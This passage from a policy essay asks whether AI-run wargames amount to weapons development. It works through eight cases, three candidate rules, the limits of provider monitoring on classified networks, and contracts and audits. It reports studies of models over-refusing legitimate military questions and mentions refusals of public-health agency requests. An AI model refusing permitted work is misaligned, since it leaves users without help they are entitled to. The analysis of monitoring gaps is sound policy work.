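The two concerns can still arise in the same game, because a biased red force can distort a requirement. In the salvo model of the convoy battle, an AI commander that fires all 20 of the blockaders' missiles at once leads the navy to ask for escorts that can each stop four missiles. Escorts that could each stop two would win the exchange against a commander who fired ten and kept the rest in reserve. An overly aggressive AI player would therefore lead the navy to double its requirement.

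### Games that might prevent wars

Supporters of wargaming can answer all of these worries by arguing that games prevent harm. A government that sees its blockade fail in a game may decide not to attempt a real one. Supporters often mention Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear catastrophe. The political scientist Paul Bracken credits it with turning senior officials against some ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war. A game can also stop a weapons programme by showing the weapon would be useless.

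These claims are plausible but hard to check, because there is little evidence of what prevented a war that never happened. Officials who dropped a plan after a game may have had other reasons. A game can also make a war look easier to win than it would be, and nobody knows how often that happens. Stopping one programme may not reduce the number of weapons, since the money may go to another.

A pacifist, who holds that war is always wrong, would reject the defence even if some games did prevent wars. On this view, wargames train officials to see war as an ordinary option and to ask how to fight well instead of whether to fight at all. The pacifist also rejects deterrence as an excuse, because it depends on being ready to do something wrong. Supporters can reply that a government that refuses to study an attack may still suffer one, and its people will be harmed. A pacifist who accepts that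 harm is consistent, but most people who write rules about AI and weapons are not pacifists, so they cannot reject the defence on these grounds.

Forge offers them a way to oppose weapons research without opposing all war. He accepts that some wars are justified and that weapons can deter attacks, but he denies that failing to prevent harm is blameworthy. By his reasoning, an AI developer that refused to help with wargames would do nothing wrong, even if one of those games would have prevented a war. Galliott disagrees. He thinks that people with the skill and resources to reduce harm have a duty to try, and he warns that if responsible manufacturers withdraw, less reputable ones may take their place. Supporters of AI wargames could say the same about AI developers. But if another company would supply an equally good game, that game would prevent the same war, so a developer can't excuse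 its share of the harm on the grounds that another company would have caused it anyway and still claim full credit for the benefit.

Preventing harm can justify helping to develop a weapon, but it doesn't change whether the help was development. A developer that accepts this justification should write an exception into its ban, as MIT's panel did for national emergencies. The exception could not depend on a game's outcome, because nobody knows the outcome until the players have finished. If a navy plans ten games about proposed weapons, and two of them will lead it to cancel a weapon, the developer can't allow only those two.

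## Eight test cases, and what a provider can see

A company that bans weapons development has to decide whether a wargame breaks the ban before anyone knows what the game will find. Five tests could guide the decision:

- Stage: is the weapon an idea, a requirement, a design, a prototype or already in service?
- Form: does the work produce experience, a judgement, a number, a design or working software?
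- Purpose: what does the user want the result for?
- Specificity: does the result concern one particular future weapon, or many possible decisions?
- Contribution: how different would the weapon be if nobody had done the work?

In the eight cases below, the work moves gradually closer to a real weapon. The details are invented, except for the flights of American test aircraft in the last case.

### Games about existing forces

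In a classroom nuclear crisis game, students govern two nuclear powers while a language model plays a third. The warheads in the game have existed for decades, the only product is what the students learn, and the teacher does not intend to develop a new weapon. The game is not weapons development under any of the tests, even if a student destroys a capital city in play. A filter that looked for alarming words would probably mistakenly flag the game as weapons development.

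A navy that trains its staff against an AI red force is also outside weapons development, because it wants its officers to get better with the ships they have. If the red force sinks the convoy nine times out of ten because the escorts' radar is too weak, an official may later quote the game's record in a request for a new radar. But the purpose was training when the model played, and the company can judge only by what it could have known then.

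Next, suppose the navy can afford to keep either twelve large escorts or a mix of eight large escorts and ten patrol boats. It already owns all the ships, and it plays 200 games with each fleet. This is force design, but it produces no information about a future weapon. The contribution test makes the case a little harder, because retiring the rejected ships may free money for a new missile, as critics say happened when the Marine Corps gave up its tanks, although the missile's designers would still learn nothing from the games.

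A game played for an arms-control negotiation produces something much closer to a weapons requirement. Suppose two countries are discussing a limit on the range of anti-ship missiles, and one delegation plays the blockade with limits of 100, 150 and 200 kilometres. It finds that neither side can stop the other's convoys if the limit is 150 kilometres or less. A weapons office could use that number to argue for a future missile with a range of 160 kilometres, but the delegation wants it in order to prevent such missiles.

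### Games about a missile that does not exist

In a concept game, the organisers give the players a missile that nobody has designed, with a range of 300 kilometres, and ask how they would fight with it. The players decide to fire from harbour and leave the small ships at home. This is an early stage, and the resulting tactics would work with any missile of about that range. But the navy is playing to find out whether such a missile would be worth having, and the game could contribute a great deal, for instance by showing that the extra range is useless because no drone can find a target so far away.

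A parameter sweep comes closer to weapons development. Analysts repeat the simulation with missile ranges from 100 to 300 kilometres, in steps of 20, and report that the convoys start to get through at 200. The navy puts that figure into its requirement. Nobody has designed the missile yet, and nobody could learn how to build it from that figure, but the sweep's purpose is to specify a particular weapon. Its contribution is harder to judge. If the navy had already settled on 200 kilometres because an ally sells a missile with that range, the sweep changed nothing, even though the analysts did the same work.

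In a simulated trial of a prototype missile, engineers enter the missile's measured speed, turning circle and sensor performance into a simulator. An AI captain tries to evade the missile in 5,000 runs. The missile hits in 62 per cent of them, and the engineers adjust its guidance software and run the trial again. This is weapons development under all five tests. The AI captain may receive the same prompts and use the same tactics as the red force in the staff training, but the data in the simulator and the engineers' reason for running it make this a weapons trial.

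### From a simulated opponent to an aircraft

In these cases a person has to act on what the AI system produces. An agent trained as a simulated opponent can itself become part of a weapon if someone installs it in an aircraft.

DARPA has taken AI pilots most of this way. Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began in 2019 and included the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 four groups of developers flew their AI software on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts twelve flight tests that month, with agents from ACE and from one of its own programmes. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. ACE's programme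 manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

In 2023 the AI agents faced human pilots in the air. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first in which AI flew an F-16 against a crewed F-16 at close range. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The flights are evidence that AI pilots could fly such attacks safely, but neither announcement gives a score that would show whether they could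 win.

Testing has since moved to ordinary fighters. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit developed under ACE. The kit lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. A follow-on programme will use these aircraft to test AI agents in groups and at longer ranges. DARPA expects the programme's results to help Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

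ACE is fairly easy to judge by its purpose, because DARPA set out to develop autonomy for air combat and chose dogfights as the practice problem. By that standard, the simulated fights of 2020 were already part of developing a military capability. But Kohler quotes Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, as saying that dogfighting was only "the problem to solve" so that testers could try autonomous systems in the air. Gray also says the lessons apply to any task. That makes the results less specific to one weapon, but air combat was still the stated aim.

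The case is harder if nobody planned the change. Suppose a company trains an agent as an opponent for student pilots, and three years later an air force installs it in an armed drone. When the company trained the agent, the only sign of weapons development was that the product was working software that chooses combat manoeuvres. The engineers who later fit it to the drone are clearly developing a weapon. Judging by ACE, that step takes a lot of further engineering, so a company could reasonably require the air force to ask permission before starting it.

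### Three rules and their mistakes

A narrow rule forbids help with designing or testing a weapon, including the software that controls it. A middle rule also forbids help with setting requirements for a specific future weapon. A wide rule also forbids help with force design and with concepts that depend on future weapons. The verdicts below assume that users tell the truth about their purpose.

| Case | Narrow rule | Middle rule | Wide rule |
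|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom nuclear crisis game | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI red force in staff training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Comparison of two existing force mixes | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Game for an arms-control negotiation | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| New concept with a hypothetical missile | Allowed | Allowed, unless the navy runs it to set a value | Forbidden |
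| Parameter sweep that sets a minimum range | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Simulated trial of a prototype | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Agent trained only as a simulated opponent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same agent, adapted to fly an armed aircraft | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The five tests don't conflict on the classroom, the staff training or the prototype. In the other cases, the verdict depends on which test counts most. The sweep, for example, is allowed if stage is decisive, because no design exists, but forbidden if purpose and specificity are. Contribution is a poor basis for a rule because nobody can measure it in advance. An idea from a classroom could shape a missile ten years later, and a trial that confirms a prototype's design may change nothing. Contribution is more useful for deciding afterwards how much blame somebody deserves.

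The narrow rule's worst flaw is that it permits the sweep, which produces the figure that the missile's designers have to meet. It also forbids some useful tests because they count as testing a weapon. For example, a lawyer reviewing the prototype may want a simulated trial to check whether its sensor misidentifies ferries as warships.

The middle rule permits some games that influence a weapon more than the sweep does. In the small-ship game, the choice to hide in inlets rather than among merchant ships roughly tripled the missile's required range. A navy could also evade the rule by having an AI system play games at 100 and 300 kilometres and letting an official choose a figure in between. The rule might also forbid a sweep that an auditor runs to show that the navy has asked for more range than it needs.

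The wide rule forbids the navy from comparing ships it already owns. It probably also forbids the arms-control game, because a delegation that decides which missiles to give up is deciding which weapons its country will have. It would forbid a university study of whether the navy needs large escorts at all, because that is force design. Yet it permits staff training with a red force that turns every incident into a nuclear exchange, because that danger doesn't involve new weapons.

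The middle rule leads to the fewest serious mistakes in these eight cases. But it depends on the user's purpose more than the other rules do, and purpose is the hardest thing for a company to check.

### What a model or a provider can observe

A language model receives the text of its task. This text usually shows what form the result will take, and it may mention the stage and the specific weapon. It includes the purpose only if the user states it, and the model can't verify the statement. For example, the AI captain evading a missile can't tell whether an instructor or a weapons engineer is running the simulator.

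Large projects also divide the work. One contractor asks a model to turn a table of distances into code, another asks it to play the blockading admiral, and a third asks for a chart. The official who combines the results may be the only person who knows that together they set a missile's range, so the contractors needn't be hiding anything.

The provider, the company that runs the model, can look for patterns across a customer's requests. Anthropic uses detection and monitoring to enforce its policy, and may warn customers, slow or limit their access, or end it. But rare violations are hard to find among ordinary requests. Suppose 100 requests in a million belong to forbidden requirement studies. A detector that recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The provider would investigate about twelve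 alarms for each real violation it found, and many of the false alarms would be triggered by requests from teachers, historians and staff colleges. If the provider lets customers download the model and run it on their own computers, it sees none of these requests.

On classified networks, a provider may see nothing even when it has a contract with the user. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see the scores and that the tool can't block anything. The court called the usage policy for the Pentagon's work "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April the company told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for deployed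 models either.

These statements helped Anthropic's case, because the government had accused it of being able to interfere with its models after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped that accusation, so the point is no longer in dispute. If the Pentagon ran the parameter sweep on Claude Gov, Anthropic probably wouldn't know unless someone told it.

Users can also save the training record, the delegation's table of range limits and the simulated opponent as files outside the provider's systems. Someone who opens those files years later may use them for a purpose the original user never considered, and the provider could not discover this by monitoring the original requests.

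### How often models refuse

If a provider can't watch how customers use a model, it can train the model to refuse forbidden tasks. Researchers have found very different rates of refusal when they ask models military questions.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with twenty years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions, choosing realistic, common queries that a model might treat as unsafe. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 to 98.2 per cent across the models. Some models also deflected questions, for example with a vague answer, or returned nothing, probably because a separate safety filter had intervened. The table gives results for six of the models and omits the few replies in which a model said it lacked the information.

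| Model | Refused | Deflected | No output | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The questions were selected because models were likely to refuse them, so these rates don't show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary work. The rates also depend on a model's settings. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 per cent of the questions when it answered directly and 83 per cent when it reasoned first. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and they argue that such models should never refuse a legitimate question. They used another language model to classify the replies. Three such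 models almost always agreed with one another, but the researchers left a full comparison with human judgements for later.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found almost no refusals when they gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question asks when an attack that will probably kill fifteen civilians is lawful. The highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent, and many models refused no questions. The researchers had reviewed the questions beforehand to remove violent content that might trigger safety filters, but words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" still seemed to cause a few refusals.

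The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap between the two studies. DeepSeek R1 refused less than any other public model on the veterans' questions, but Johns and colleagues single it out for refusing questions in nine of their twelve categories. GPT-5.2's refusals evidently depend on more than how violent the subject is, since it refused almost everything the veterans asked but played through Payne's simulated nuclear crises and ordered tactical strikes.

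Neither study shows whether a model can apply a rule about weapons development. Both treat every question as legitimate, so they count every refusal as an error and can't detect the opposite error, helping with something forbidden. A better test would include fifty versions of each of the eight cases and measure both errors. If a model refused the classroom game as often as the sweep, it would not be applying any of the three rules.

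Refusals also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic warns that a block by its safeguards doesn't necessarily mean the customer has broken its policy. In 2025, according to the California court, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

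For a supplier to the Pentagon, refusals now carry a legal risk as well. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that when the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, it cited refusals even though the company had resolved them. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the majority was concerned with work that the Department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". A company that trained a model to refuse requirement studies would therefore be safer if its contract clearly excluded them.

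### Contracts, reviewers and audits

Contract terms can address a game's purpose better than monitoring can, because they bind the customer, who knows that purpose. A clause could define weapons development, require the customer to name any future weapon that a game concerns, and forbid new uses of the results without permission. That ban would cover the simulated opponent later used in a drone. But a contract works only if the customer is honest or the company is willing to end the agreement. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement with the Pentagon over a violation, though it doesn't expect to.

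A company may also be unable to get such a clause. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Setting a missile's minimum range is lawful, so the standard wording would permit the sweep. A supplier that wanted the middle rule would have to negotiate an exception. When Anthropic tried to keep two much narrower limits, the dispute ended up in court.

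Human reviewers can ask what a study is for and notice when the answer makes no sense. OpenAI assigns engineers and safety researchers with security clearances to its Pentagon work, and they could do this. The company also says the automated classifiers in its safety software will let it independently verify that the Department respects its limits. Those limits don't cover weapons requirements, but if the contract forbade requirement studies, reviewers could check for them under the same arrangement.

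Reviewers have weaknesses too, because they depend on what project staff show them and their employer may lose a customer if they object. If a navy runs hundreds of games, reviewers would probably have to approve types of game rather than each game, much as MIT's panel wanted a committee to judge research projects, not every calculation.

A company could vet customers outside government in advance. Anthropic already lets some cybersecurity and life-science customers apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar scheme for wargaming would let a staff college or university explain its work once, so that its students did not have to get past a refusal in every crisis game. The company would know who the customer is and what they intend, but not what they do with the results.

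An audit is the best of the three remedies for finding out what a game contributed and whether anyone reused its results, because it happens after the game and can cover the whole path from the sponsor's request to the final requirement. Auditors also avoid having to judge requests in isolation. If three games in a hundred broke the rule, an auditor who examined the full records of twenty, chosen at random, would have about an even chance of finding at least one that did.

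The auditor would need a security clearance, and the customer would have to keep records that link each game to the decisions it informed. OpenAI's published safeguards rely on its own staff and software and don't mention an outside auditor. An audit would also come too late to keep the 200-kilometre figure out of the requirement, although the prospect of one might make an official more careful about how the navy describes the sweep. A contract clause backed by such an audit would probably be the only practical way to enforce the middle rule on a network the provider can't monitor.
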